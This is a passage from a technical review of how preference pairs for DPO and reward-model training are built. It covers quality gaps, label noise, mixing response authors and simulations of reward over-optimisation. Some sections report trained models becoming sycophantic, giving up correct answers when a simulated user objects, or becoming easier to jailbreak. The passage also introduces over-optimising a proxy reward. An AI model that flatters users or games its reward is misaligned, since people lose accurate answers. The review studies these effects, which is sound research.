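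Filtering raters by consistency can change whose views the data represent. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters scored prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In a simulation with panels of five, they found 17 reversals using only the more consistent half and 11 using only the less consistent half.

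Ghafouri and colleagues describe the inconsistent raters as biased towards permissiveness. But those raters may instead have drawn finer distinctions between mild and severe prompts on the same theme, which would raise their inconsistency ratios and lower their average scores. Choosing between these explanations would take repeated ratings of identical prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train reward models on the filtered data and leave open whether filtering would improve such models.

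## Training experiments: how large the quality gap within a pair should be

Raters label close pairs less consistently, but this hurts a developer only if the labels train a worse model. Since 2025 several teams have tested this by building sets of preference pairs with different quality gaps and training a model on each set. Most used a reward model or a language model instead of human raters to score the responses, so their experiments measure how the gap affects the trained model but not how it affects human labels.

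### Twenty-one kinds of pair

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tries to fix a common training method. A developer samples several responses to a prompt from the model in training, scores them with a reward model, and runs DPO on the best response against the worst. When the researchers tried this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model from 2024, its win rate rose from 45.2% with five samples per prompt to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400, even though more samples should give clearer pairs.

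These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts. A language model compares the trained model's answer to each prompt with an answer from a fixed reference model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons that the trained model wins. Language model judges tend to favour longer answers, so the length-controlled version uses a regression to estimate the win rate if both answers were equally long. A win rate near 48% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, not counting differences between training runs.

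To find out which pairs work best, the team went through four steps.

1. They sampled 200 responses to each prompt and scored them with a published reward model.
2. They picked seven responses per prompt, namely the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations (SD) on either side of it.
3. They paired the seven in every possible way, always treating the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. This gave 21 datasets.
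4. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each dataset with DPO.

Doing this for four models produced 84 trained models. The table gives the length-controlled win rates (%) for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 23.75 before training.

| Rejected response | Chosen: −2 SD | −1 SD | Mean | +1 SD | +2 SD | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 25.42 | 32.22 | 37.72 | 39.20 | 42.63 | 43.11 |
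| −2 SD | | 29.58 | 38.79 | 44.94 | 48.18 | 48.12 |
| −1 SD | | | 31.34 | 43.71 | 47.73 | 47.79 |
| Mean | | | | 36.00 | 47.81 | 47.69 |
| +1 SD | | | | | 34.63 | 38.14 |
| +2 SD | | | | | | 25.94 |

The highest score, 48.18, came from pairing a response at +2 SD with one at −2 SD. Best against worst gave 43.11, and +2 SD against +1 SD gave only 34.63. The other three models followed roughly the same pattern:

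| Pair | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.50 | 23.75 | 6.90 | 17.63 |
| +2 SD against +1 SD | 15.86 | 34.63 | 11.23 | 21.90 |
| +2 SD against −2 SD | 19.45 | 48.18 | 18.09 | 32.62 |
| Best against −2 SD | 19.07 | 48.12 | 19.59 | 34.23 |
| Best against worst | 16.82 | 43.11 | 15.86 | 33.49 |

Mistral-7B-Instruct is a partial exception, since best against worst did slightly better than +2 SD against −2 SD. Its KL penalty was ten times as strong as the other models', which may have limited the damage from extreme pairs.

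### Why small and extreme gaps lost

Xiao and colleagues attribute the poor results of small gaps to underfitting. When they paired the best response with the one at +2 SD, the training loss hardly fell, apparently because the model could not find a consistent difference to learn. Pairing the best response with the worst gave the lowest training loss of the six datasets they tracked but a weaker win rate, which they interpret as overfitting. The worst of 200 responses is an outlier, and a model can learn to avoid its peculiarities without learning much that helps on ordinary prompts.

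They support this by calculating that the expected gap between the best and worst of n responses grows roughly as 2 · SD · √(2 ln n). When they put this gap into the Bradley–Terry loss, a large n pushes the loss towards zero and leaves little to learn from. But DPO replaces the response scores with the policy's own probabilities, so every pair has a gap of zero when training starts. The gaps are also too small for this effect on the two prompts whose scores they plot. The standard deviations there were 0.004 and 0.010, so with 200 responses the formula gives a gap below 0.07, which leaves the loss far from zero.

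Their grid suggests that the rejected response caused more of the trouble than the size of the gap did. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 200 responses lies about 2.7 SD above the mean and the worst about 2.7 SD below. Pairing the best response with one at −2 SD then gives the same 4.7 SD gap as pairing one at +2 SD with the worst, but the win rates were 48.12 and 42.63. A very bad rejected response may be garbled or off topic, and a model learns little from it because it could mostly avoid such responses already.

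The pattern held when the team drew 400 responses per prompt. Training on pairs at +2 and −2 SD scored 50.71, against 42.01 for pairing the best response with the worst. They recommend taking the rejected response from a small sample, as the worst of five, and the chosen response from as large a sample as the developer can manage. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for −2 SD, although under a normal distribution it would average around −1.2 SD. The difference hardly matters, because rejected responses at −1 and −2 SD gave equally good results when paired with the best responses. With 400 samples, the recommended method scored 49.1, against 42.0 for pairing best with worst.

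### The level of the pair matters as well as the gap

Widening the gap beyond 2 SD barely changed the Llama-3-8B-Instruct win rate. With the chosen response at +2 SD, the win rate was 47.81 with the rejected response at the mean, 47.73 at −1 SD and 48.18 at −2 SD. Raising the quality of both responses while keeping them 2 SD apart made a large difference. The win rate was 38.79 with the chosen response at the mean, 43.71 at +1 SD and 47.81 at +2 SD.

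He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, found the same effect with different data. They had a language model score responses from 0 to 9, then built three datasets with similar distributions of score gaps but chosen responses of different quality. Training on pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or more beat training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less by an average of 9.35 points across a set of benchmarks.

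This suggests that when a developer divides a pool into levels, pairs from the top level are more useful for DPO than pairs from the bottom. DPO makes the chosen response more likely, so the quality of that response matters directly. The result may not carry over to reward models, which also have to recognise poor responses.

High quality in both responses does not make up for the lack of a quality gap between them, however. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on 2,000 pairs in which both responses had the same score. The model's length-controlled win rate fell from 3.73 to 2.68 when both responses were good, and to 2.88 when both were bad.

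### Sorting a public dataset by gap

In their main experiment, Pang and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 pairs of responses rated by a language model. They split the pairs into three groups by the difference between the two ratings, drew 5,000 pairs at random from each group, and trained Llama-3-8B on each sample with DPO. The widest gaps gave the highest AlpacaEval 2 win rates, with and without the length correction, and win rates fell as the gaps shrank. The model also learned to separate chosen from rejected responses faster and more clearly when the gaps were wide.

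One possible cause is likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of both responses. The DPO loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. If the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 1 and that of the rejected response falls by 3, the loss improves even though the model has become less likely to give the better answer. Displacement is more likely when the two responses share much of their wording, because lowering the probability of one also lowers that of the other.

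Their remedy, MixDPO, treats close pairs differently:

- The developer sorts the pairs from the widest gap to the narrowest.
- Pairs with a gap of at least 0.5 go through ordinary DPO.
- For the remaining 7,387 pairs, the developer drops the rejected response and trains the model to reproduce the chosen one word by word. This is supervised fine-tuning, and its loss can only push the chosen response's probability up.

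With Llama-3-8B and GPT-4.1 as the judge, MixDPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.42, compared with 9.37 for plain DPO and 8.85 for SelectiveDPO, which discards difficult pairs. With Mistral-7B, MixDPO raised the rate from 5.14 to 7.67.

There are reasons to be cautious about these gains. The Llama model's win rate before correcting for length was 36.65%, more than 22 points above the corrected rate, while the difference for DPO was about 7 points. That suggests MixDPO's answers were much longer than the reference answers, although Pang and colleagues credit the supervised stage with restraining length. On Arena-Hard, which also uses a language model as judge, MixDPO won 16.6% of comparisons and plain DPO won 20.4%. MixDPO was also sensitive to which pairs went through the supervised stage. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5, which sent about half the pairs there, cut the length-controlled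 win rate to 3.80%. When the team swapped the closest tenth of the pairs with the next closest tenth, the rate was 8.72%, below plain DPO.

MixDPO calls close pairs "small-margin preferences", but it uses them for supervised training, where the label only decides which response the model imitates. If the two responses are nearly equal, a wrong label does little harm, because the model still imitates an answer that is almost as good. The pairs helped as examples of good writing, but the experiment gives no evidence that the comparisons themselves were useful.

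### Evidence in favour of closer pairs

He and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about wide gaps. They used DPO to train a stronger model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that already followed instructions well, on pairs whose scores differed by 1 point, by 2 or 3 points, or by at least 4. They tested each resulting model on six benchmarks covering chat, reasoning, coding and mathematics.

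Moderate gaps did best on average, but close pairs were only 1.29 points behind, while wide pairs were 5.42 points behind. On Arena-Hard, moderate gaps led close pairs by 0.2 points and wide pairs by 11.8. He et al. suggest that close pairs contain more noise and that wide pairs encourage overfitting.

Smaller quality gaps also worked better in a related test from the same study. For each prompt, the team scored five responses from different models and calculated the variance of the scores. Training on prompts with a variance of at most 1.5 produced better models than training on prompts with higher variance, by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard. If the scores are normally distributed, two random responses to a low-variance prompt differ by at most about 1.4 points on average.

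This evidence comes from DPO, and a reward model might respond differently. But it agrees with the theoretical result that labels on close pairs carry the most information when raters are attentive. The gap also contributed little compared with other choices. When the team improved its recipe one step at a time, adding moderate gaps raised the average score by 0.45 points, and the next step, requiring higher-scoring responses, raised it by another 1.36.

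Several differences between the studies could explain why wide gaps did best for Pang and colleagues and worst for He and colleagues. The studies used different rating scales, so a "wide" gap in one may correspond to a "moderate" gap in the other. The starting models also differed. A weak model may still learn from the contrast between a good answer and a poor one, while a strong model rarely writes the poor one and may learn more from finer distinctions. Neither study tested this explanation. The studies also differed in which models wrote the responses.

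### Filtering human labels for a reward model

The experiment that most closely resembles the situation of a developer with human raters is in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025). They used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of about 160,000 human comparisons, and measured how the quality gap affected a reward model and then the policy trained with it. They changed the data after people had labelled it, so the changes could not affect how the raters behaved.

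The team trained a first reward model on all the labels and used it to score both responses in every pair. The absolute difference between the two scores is the pair's "preference difference". They then selected subsets of the pairs with the largest differences, ranging from 40% to 90% of all pairs. They trained a new reward model on each subset and used it to train a policy by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they did the same with random subsets. GPT-4 judged the policies' answers against the responses people had preferred in the test data. The table shows the best result (win rate, %) for each kind of subset.

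| Model | Before training | All pairs | Random subset | Widest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 44.1 | 64.8 | 61.5 | 69.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 53.1 | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.1 | 64.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 |

The best proportion to keep was 40%, 60% and 50%, respectively. Keeping the pairs with the widest gaps beat using all the data by between 5 and 11 points. For Mistral, however, a random 60% of the data also beat the full dataset, by 4.5 points. Discarding data at random should not help, so differences of that size may well be noise. Filtering also raised the win rate of DPO on Llama-2-7B from 66.8% to 73.6%. Reward models trained only on the pairs with the smallest differences had an accuracy below 50%, worse than guessing.

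Their theory starts from the fact that a pair usually gets one label. Suppose the better response should win with probability p and is ahead by a score gap of d. Ordinary training puts all its weight on the recorded winner, while an ideal loss would give weight p to one outcome and 1 − p to the other. For one pair, the squared difference between the two losses is

(1 − p)² · d²

Lin and colleagues calculate the average of this over the dataset by multiplying two separate averages, and conclude that the error is smallest when p is high and varies little. Multiplying the averages is valid only if p and d are independent, but p is the Bradley–Terry probability for d. Without assuming independence, the error is zero for a tie, rises to about 0.08 near a gap of 1.3, and falls to 0.02 at a gap of 3. The formula therefore gives no reason to discard the closest pairs before moderately close ones.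 It also assumes that the recorded winner is always the better response. If labels are instead drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, the errors in the loss cancel out over many pairs.

The measured gain in the reward models themselves is modest. Lin and colleagues report higher "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that the model gives to the response people preferred. Accuracy, the share of test pairs ranked correctly, stayed about the same. Multiplying every score by a constant could raise calibrated accuracy without changing any ranking.

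Unless the training code rescaled the rewards, wider score differences could still change the policy, because larger rewards have much the same effect as a weaker KL penalty. This may explain some of the gain. A developer could check by tuning the penalty separately for each reward model.

The gain may also come from removing wrong labels. The team had GPT-4 judge 512 of the training pairs 12 times each. Among the fifth with the largest differences, its 12 judgments were unanimous on more than half the pairs, and it matched the human label on 83%. Among the fifth with the smallest differences, its judgments were unanimous on less than 40%, and it apparently agreed with the human labels less than 50% of the time.

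### How much label noise a reward model tolerates

If filtering works by removing wrong labels, its value depends on how much harm those labels do. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested this by randomly reversing labels in four public datasets. They trained reward models from four starting models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. In their summary, reversing up to 30–40% of the labels did not affect performance.

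Their own figures are less reassuring. With 30% of the labels reversed, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, but these percentages understate the loss because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. For example, a model that fell from a peak of 70% to 65% would keep 93% of its peak accuracy but lose a quarter of its advantage over guessing. The lowest figure, 79%, was for Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF. If that model's peak was 65%, it would have ended at 51%.

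Random label flips should shrink score gaps, and Shen and colleagues' models showed this effect, with predicted probabilities moving towards 50% as noise increased. If 30% of labels were reversed, a true gap of 2 would look like a gap of about 0.6. Each label on a tied pair would carry only 16% of its original information, so a developer would need about six times as many labels to get the same information.

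Reward models trained on HH-RLHF lost their confident predictions faster than those trained on most of the other datasets, so Shen and colleagues suspected that its labels were already noisier. Lin and colleagues also used HH-RLHF, so their filter might help less with cleaner labels. Shen and colleagues also compared random pairs with pairs whose responses had dissimilar text. The dissimilar pairs helped the smallest reward model but made little difference to those with a billion parameters or more.

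Later work on real datasets treats misordered pairs as a more serious problem. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) report in *When Data Is the Algorithm* that such pairs are common in public DPO datasets and make the trained models worse. They also found that filtering on a single signal, such as a reward model's score, was not enough.

### Do the results apply to human raters?

In the experiments by Xiao, Pang, He and their colleagues, the same scores decided how far apart two responses were and which one was better. Errors in the scores therefore produce wrong labels mostly in close pairs. As a hypothetical example, suppose the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with human judgement of responses to the same prompt, and both are normally distributed. People would then prefer the chosen response in about 95% of pairs at +2 and −2 SD, but in only 66% of pairs at +2 and +1 SD. About a third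 of the labels in the close dataset would be wrong, even if human raters were perfectly attentive.

Human raters would read the close pairs and could correct many of these labels. Under the same assumptions, if the scorer rates two responses 1 SD apart, people would rate them about 1.1 SD apart on average, but not always in the same order. Pairs with small gaps may therefore have done worse partly because the scorer could not order the responses reliably. But people also make mistakes on close pairs, and the experiments don't show whether they would make fewer than the scorer.

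Djuhera and colleagues provide some evidence that scorers disagree. They applied a separate reward model to four public datasets with mixed sources of labels, and the model gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. Two responses that one scorer rates far apart may therefore get similar scores from another, or be ranked in the opposite order.

Using language models as judges adds a second kind of circularity. If the scorer and the judge both score a certain style highly, training on pairs with wide gaps in that style will produce models that the judge prefers, whether or not people do. Length is the best-known example. It does not seem to explain the main result of the 21-pair experiment, because the win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell in the same order with and without the length correction. The uncorrected rates were 50.46 for +2 against −2 SD, 43.97 for best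 against worst and 32.93 for +2 against +1 SD. The correction does not cover confident tone or heavy formatting. Lin and colleagues report win rates without a length correction.

The quality gap mattered much less on tests with fixed answers, which don't depend on a judge's taste. Xiao and colleagues kept the worst of five samples as the rejected response and raised the number of samples from which they picked the chosen response from 5 to 200. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 mostly rose, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed between 75% and 77% with no trend, compared with 75% before training. Fixed-answer tests measure knowledge and reasoning more than helpfulness, so these results don't show whether people would notice the improvement.

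A test with people would be feasible. A developer could score a pool of responses, have raters label 5,000 pairs at each of four quality gaps, train a model on each set and ask other people to compare the models' outputs. That would take 20,000 training labels, less than a third of the number Stiennon and colleagues collected for their final reward model in 2020.

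## Training experiments: responses from one model or from many

Responses from different models differ in style as well as quality. One model may use bullet points and cheerful openings, while another writes plain paragraphs. If the first model also writes most of the better answers, a learner can get most labels right by rewarding bullet points and ignoring quality. This shortcut learning is a particular risk in a global pool, which mixes responses from models of unequal ability.

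Since 2025 several teams have compared mixed pools with pairs from a single model. They trained policies with DPO and mostly took labels from a reward model, a language model or a rule that prefers one author's responses to another's. Their evidence is therefore about how the choice of responses affects the trained policy, and almost none of it involves human raters.

### How an author's habits predict the label

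Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how far a single habit can take a learner. Suppose a strong model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and a weak one in 30%, and the developer always labels the strong model's answer as better. The learner picks the answer with bullet points and tosses a coin when both or neither have them. It matches the label with probability

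accuracy = ½ + ½ · |p_preferred − p_rejected|

where the two p's are the shares of preferred and rejected answers with bullet points. Here that is 75%. Collecting more prompts doesn't help, because the two models keep their habits.

If a judge decides each pair on its merits, the weak model sometimes wins, so bullet points predict the label less well. A learner that picks up many such stylistic habits can almost always tell which model wrote a response, and it will then predict the label correctly as often as the strong model wins. The table assumes that the judge ignores bullet points.

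| Share of pairs the stronger author wins | Accuracy from bullet points alone | Accuracy from recognising the author |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (label always follows the author) | 75% | 100% |
| 88% (quality gap of 2) | 69% | 88% |
| 73% (quality gap of 1) | 62% | 73% |
| 50% (equal authors) | 50% | 50% |

Stratifying by ability therefore weakens the shortcut, since models of equal ability beat each other about equally often, but it may not remove it. Curci and colleagues point out that a habit can be uninformative on average but informative within each subject. If one of two equally able models wins at maths and the other at creative writing, a learner that can tell the subjects apart can still use the models' styles to predict the winner.

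### Seven ways to build safety pairs

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested mixing response sources on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They fine-tuned each model on 100,000 examples, half of them about safety. They then built preference pairs in seven ways from the same 10,000 prompts in SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and trained the models on them with DPO. After training, they gave each model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, grade the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of answers with the worst grade.

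| Preferred response | Rejected response | Average of six models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 53.8 | 30–66 |
| A larger open model's | The model's own | 54.8 | 33–69 |
| The one people preferred in SafeRLHF | The model's own | 56.5 | 31–69 |
| Best from six models of similar size | Worst from the same six | 28.3 | 3–45 |
| Best from all eleven models | Worst from the same eleven | 22.2 | 4–39 |
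| SafeRLHF's original human-labelled pairs | | 25.7 | 4–41 |
| The model's own best | The model's own worst | 14.3 | 1–29 |

A reward model chose the best and worst responses. All six models were safest when trained on their own responses, and repeating the experiment with prompts from HH-RLHF led to the same conclusion. Mixing sources did not harm general ability in the same way. With pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts, each model's average over five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks varied by at most two points between methods.

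The 40-point difference between the GPT-4o pairs and the model's own pairs overstates the effect of mixing responses from different models, because the labelling also differed. Nobody checked that GPT-4o's answer was safer than the one it was paired with. After safety fine-tuning, the model's own answer may already have been a refusal, in which case labelling it as rejected would have trained the model to refuse less. Comparing the model's own pairs with the pool of eleven is fairer, since a reward model chose the pairs in both, and gives a difference of 8 points.

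Even that difference depends on the measure. The study also counted answers that lacked stock refusal phrases, and there the pool of eleven did better, with 36% of answers lacking them against 54% for the models' own pairs. This keyword test may have missed refusals in unusual wording, so GPT-4o's grades are probably more reliable. Still, the advantage of own responses over a judged pool is less certain than their advantage over GPT-4o pairs.

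### A loss that fell too fast

With the GPT-4o pairs, the training loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps. With the model's own pairs, it fell slowly and stayed fairly high. Wang and colleagues interpret the fast drop as a sign that the model had found a superficial way to tell the two sources of responses apart.

They then trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of a response, to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. It scored preferred responses close to 1 and rejected ones close to 0 on the GPT-4o pairs, with hardly any overlap, but the scores overlapped a good deal on the model's own pairs.

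Across all the models and datasets, safety was highest when the classifier could separate the training data moderately well. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn style from data that are very easy to separate, while data that are very hard to separate contain too few real differences in safety, or contradictory labels.

A classifier could also easily separate perfect refusals from harmful answers, which is the difference that safety training should teach, so easy separation doesn't prove that a model has learned a shortcut. The team therefore looked for the shortcut directly, using pairs of human-preferred and self-generated responses. The rate of harmful answers was initially 51%. It was 49% after they matched the average length of preferred and rejected responses, 60% after they removed formatting debris, and 53% when they kept only pairs whose two responses were equally relevant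 to the prompt. With 100 requests, each rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so none of these changes is clearly different from chance. The shortcut may lie in subtler features, or wrong labels may have caused much of the harm.

### Large wanted differences, small incidental ones

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a score for judging pairs before training. Their distance-calibrated reward margin divides the wanted difference between two responses by the total difference:

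DCRM = (σ(r) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1)

Here r is the reward model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the rejected one, and σ is the Bradley–Terry curve. The edit distance e is the number of word-piece insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one response into the other. The term p is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities the model assigns to the two responses before training.

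Suppose two pairs both have a reward difference of 0.03, so the numerator is 0.0075. If one pair has e = 400 and p = 30 and the other has e = 540 and p = 225, the first scores almost 80% higher. The formula treats as noise any difference that the reward model does not value.

Huang and Goyal compared three types of dataset, all built from 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. In the first, a reward model chose the best and worst of five responses from one model. The second paired a response from Google's Gemma 2 9B with one from Mistral 7B, and the reward model chose the winner. The third used the same pairs as the second but always labelled Gemma's response as better. The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval.

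| Training pairs | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.57 | 14.15 |
| Both from the model in training | 22.36 | 22.80 |
| Both from Gemma | 15.89 | 24.57 |
| Both from Mistral | 15.49 | 19.43 |
| Gemma and Mistral, judged | 14.13 | 20.01 |
| Gemma and Mistral, Gemma always preferred | 13.26 | 10.31 |

Across a larger set of training runs, a dataset's average score correlated moderately (0.59) with the improvement in win rate. The correlation was weaker for the reward difference alone (0.43), edit distance (−0.51) and the log-probability difference (−0.55).

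The last two rows of the table come closest to isolating the author shortcut, because only the labels differ. Gemma had written about 70% of the responses that the reward model preferred, so always preferring Gemma reversed about 30% of the labels. This roughly halved the Llama 3.2 model's win rate but made little difference to Llama 2's. The drop could come from the reversed labels, which were probably wrong, or from the author becoming a perfect predictor of the label, and the experiment can't separate the two. Gemma used more emojis than Mistral, and this habit showed up in the trained models' answers.

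The single-author datasets had an advantage because their pairs were chosen from five responses per prompt, while the mixed datasets had only one response from each author. When Huang and Goyal drew several responses from both Gemma and Mistral and picked the cross-author pair with the highest DCRM, the win rate rose from 20.01 to 24.53 for Llama 3.2 and from 14.13 to 16.82 for Llama 2. For Llama 3.2, the smaller model, these mixed pairs worked as well as pairs of its own responses.

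### Weak responses that taught a stronger model

Always preferring the stronger model's response worked well in a different setting. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on example answers. Its developers had built preference data for it from about 271,000 prompts, using responses from models of up to about 70 billion parameters and roughly $10,000 of GPT-4o scoring. Geng and colleagues used the same prompts but no judge, taking every preferred response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

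Training on pairs of responses from the 3B and 1.5B models raised the trained model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, while the original data raised it to 63.0. The 3B model itself averaged 57.5, and the 1.5B model 45.8. Training on pairs from the 1.5B model and a 0.5B model raised the average to 59.3.

DPO can learn from weak responses because it learns from the difference between them. Geng and colleagues showed this with a model that used 5.9 bold headings per answer on average. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two taught it that more headings were better, and the average rose to 81.1, with almost every word turned into a heading. The same process would exaggerate an incidental difference in style as readily as a real improvement.

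They also proved a version of the result for a simple yes-or-no classifier, represented by a list of weights. Preference training moves the student's weights in the direction

weights of the better teacher − weights of the worse teacher

Errors that the teachers share cancel out in the subtraction. The remaining difference points partly towards the right answer, because the better teacher is closer to it, and partly in other directions. Training on it improves the student unless those other directions strengthen the student's own mistakes enough to outweigh the gain. If the teachers' errors are random, they rarely do so in a model with many weights. For example, if the student is 80% accurate, the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, and the model has more than 2,000 weights, at least 90% of teacher pairs would improve the student. However, real models' habits are not random, and they recur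 on every prompt.

Labels based on model size agreed with GPT-4o's judgement on 80.5% of pairs. When the team relabelled the same pairs with GPT-4o, the average was 62.9, so labelling by model size did no visible harm. This result may differ from that for the Gemma and Mistral pairs because the two Qwen models belong to one family and probably differ less in style. Geng and colleagues also used different tests, mostly benchmarks with fixed answers.

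However, training made Tülu easier to jailbreak, that is, to trick with a prompt into answering harmful requests. Its average score on three tests of jailbreak resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7 with the Qwen pairs and to 79.1 with the original data. The 3B Qwen model was itself easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model (57.6 against 71.1), so the pairs favoured the model that was worse on this trait.

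### Traits that no single example shows

Developers have since used delta learning. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes pairing responses that no longer helped the model directly with even worse ones. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined a side effect in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. In about half of the preference data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 chose between responses from a pool of 23 models.

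To measure sycophancy, the team asked each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly. A simulated user then objected, and the team counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. The rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% afterwards.

- With only the fixed-author pairs, it was 35%.
- With the same pairs and the labels reversed, it was 0.6%.
- With only the judged pairs, the rate rose less than half as much as it did with the full dataset.

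The larger Qwen model gave in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. In 15 more training runs with different pairs of teachers, the log ratio of the teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

The team found no example in the data of a model giving in to a user who objects. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and filtering out suspicious examples did little unless it removed a large part of the dataset. Matching responses on length or format would therefore probably not have prevented the problem. More varied authors seem to have reduced it, but GPT-4.1's judgement also differed from the fixed rule, so variety may not explain the whole reduction.

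Curci and colleagues found that training on a fixed pair of models can also reduce general ability. They trained six models on a dataset in which several models wrote the responses and a language model judged them, and again on the same prompts with Qwen3-4B's response always preferred to Qwen3-0.6B's. The judged dataset improved all six on average, but the fixed pair made half of them worse and gave the others little or no gain. In a further test, OLMo-2 1B gained 4.8 points on average from the judged data and lost 0.1 across several fixed pairs. Using responses from more than two models, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most of the trained models.

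This conflicts with the findings of Geng and colleagues, who matched the results of judged data on both Tülu and OLMo-2 7B. Curci and colleagues used newer teachers, smaller students in most cases and a version of DPO that adjusts for length. It is unclear which of these differences matters.

### The model's own responses and answers out of its reach

The usual argument for on-policy data is that pairs of responses the model might write itself correct its real behaviour most directly. This is also a reason to collect new pairs as the model changes. The Llama-2-7B-Chat results support the argument, since pairs of the model's own responses beat pairs from any other model by more than 6 points. The Llama 3.2 results are less clear. Pairs written by Gemma gave a higher win rate than the model's own pairs on AlpacaEval (24.57 against 22.80) but a lower one on Arena-Hard (15.91 against 18.88).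 Taking both responses from the same model may matter about as much as whether that model is the one being trained.

Mixing in responses from other models can add correct answers that the model being trained rarely or never produces. If a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time, five samples will include a correct solution only about 5% of the time, and 200 samples about 87% of the time. A stronger model that solves it half the time would usually produce a correct solution within two attempts.

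For DPO, however, the evidence that such answers help is weak. Geng and colleagues found that once the preferred responses were about as good as the model's own, better ones added little. Two of their 21 pairings left the model worse than it was before training. In both, the preferred answers came from a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 32 or 14 billion. Both pairings caused likelihood displacement, so training may have moved the model away from good answers. Supervised fine-tuning gave steadily better results as the model that wrote the answers got stronger. A developer with access to much better answers may therefore do better to use them for supervised fine-tuning and take the preference pairs from weaker sources.

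Specialist data can still improve a model in one area while making it worse in another. Djuhera and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a public dataset of coding pairs. Its score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, rose from 57.9 to 70.7, while its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 55.0 to 45.1. A mixture they selected from five datasets gave better results than the best single dataset and was 30% smaller. The datasets differed in tasks and labels as well as in the models that wrote the responses, so the gain may have little to do with using more models.

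### When to match authors

Matching on author is most useful when one author usually wins and its style has little to do with quality. To match on author, a developer can take both responses from one model, or pair models that win equally often within each subject. Neither method removes biases in the labels, such as a preference for longer answers.

Matching on style does harm when the style is part of what makes an answer good. Geng and colleagues found pairs in which the 3B model showed its reasoning and the 1.5B model gave only the answer. Matching responses on length or format would discard these pairs. When Huang and Goyal took matching further, dropping the reward difference from their formula and choosing the most similar pairs, Llama 2's win rate fell from 22.41 to 14.81.

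A reward model may need more varied training responses than a DPO-trained policy, because during reinforcement learning it has to score responses unlike the ones it started with. None of these experiments trained a separate reward model on the different pools, so they don't show how much variety it needs.

A developer could also keep pairs from different models and balance how often each model wins. If Gemma beats Mistral in 700 of 1,000 pairs, keeping all 300 Mistral wins and a random 300 Gemma wins leaves 600 pairs in which knowing which model wrote a response doesn't help predict the label. This discards 400 pairs and raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose Gemma's response is really better in 75% of the pairs and 10% of all labels are wrong, which would produce those 700 wins. A quarter of Mistral's wins would then be mistakes, compared with 4% of Gemma's, and the balanced set would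 have about 14% wrong labels instead of 10%. Asking a second rater to check the 300 Mistral wins would catch many of the mistakes.

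## Simulations: how preference data limits safe optimisation

To study over-optimisation, researchers have to measure the true reward repeatedly during training as the proxy reward rises, and paying people for all those judgements would be very expensive. Simulations replace the people with a large reward model, so researchers can follow every step from preference labels to over-optimisation except the behaviour of human raters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the method at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

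1. Take a large reward model and treat its score as the true reward. Researchers call this score the gold reward.
2. Sample pairs of responses from a policy, and label the response with the higher gold reward as preferred.
3. Train a much smaller reward model, the proxy, on these labels.
4. Optimise the policy against the proxy, measuring the gold reward along the way.

### The curves from 2022

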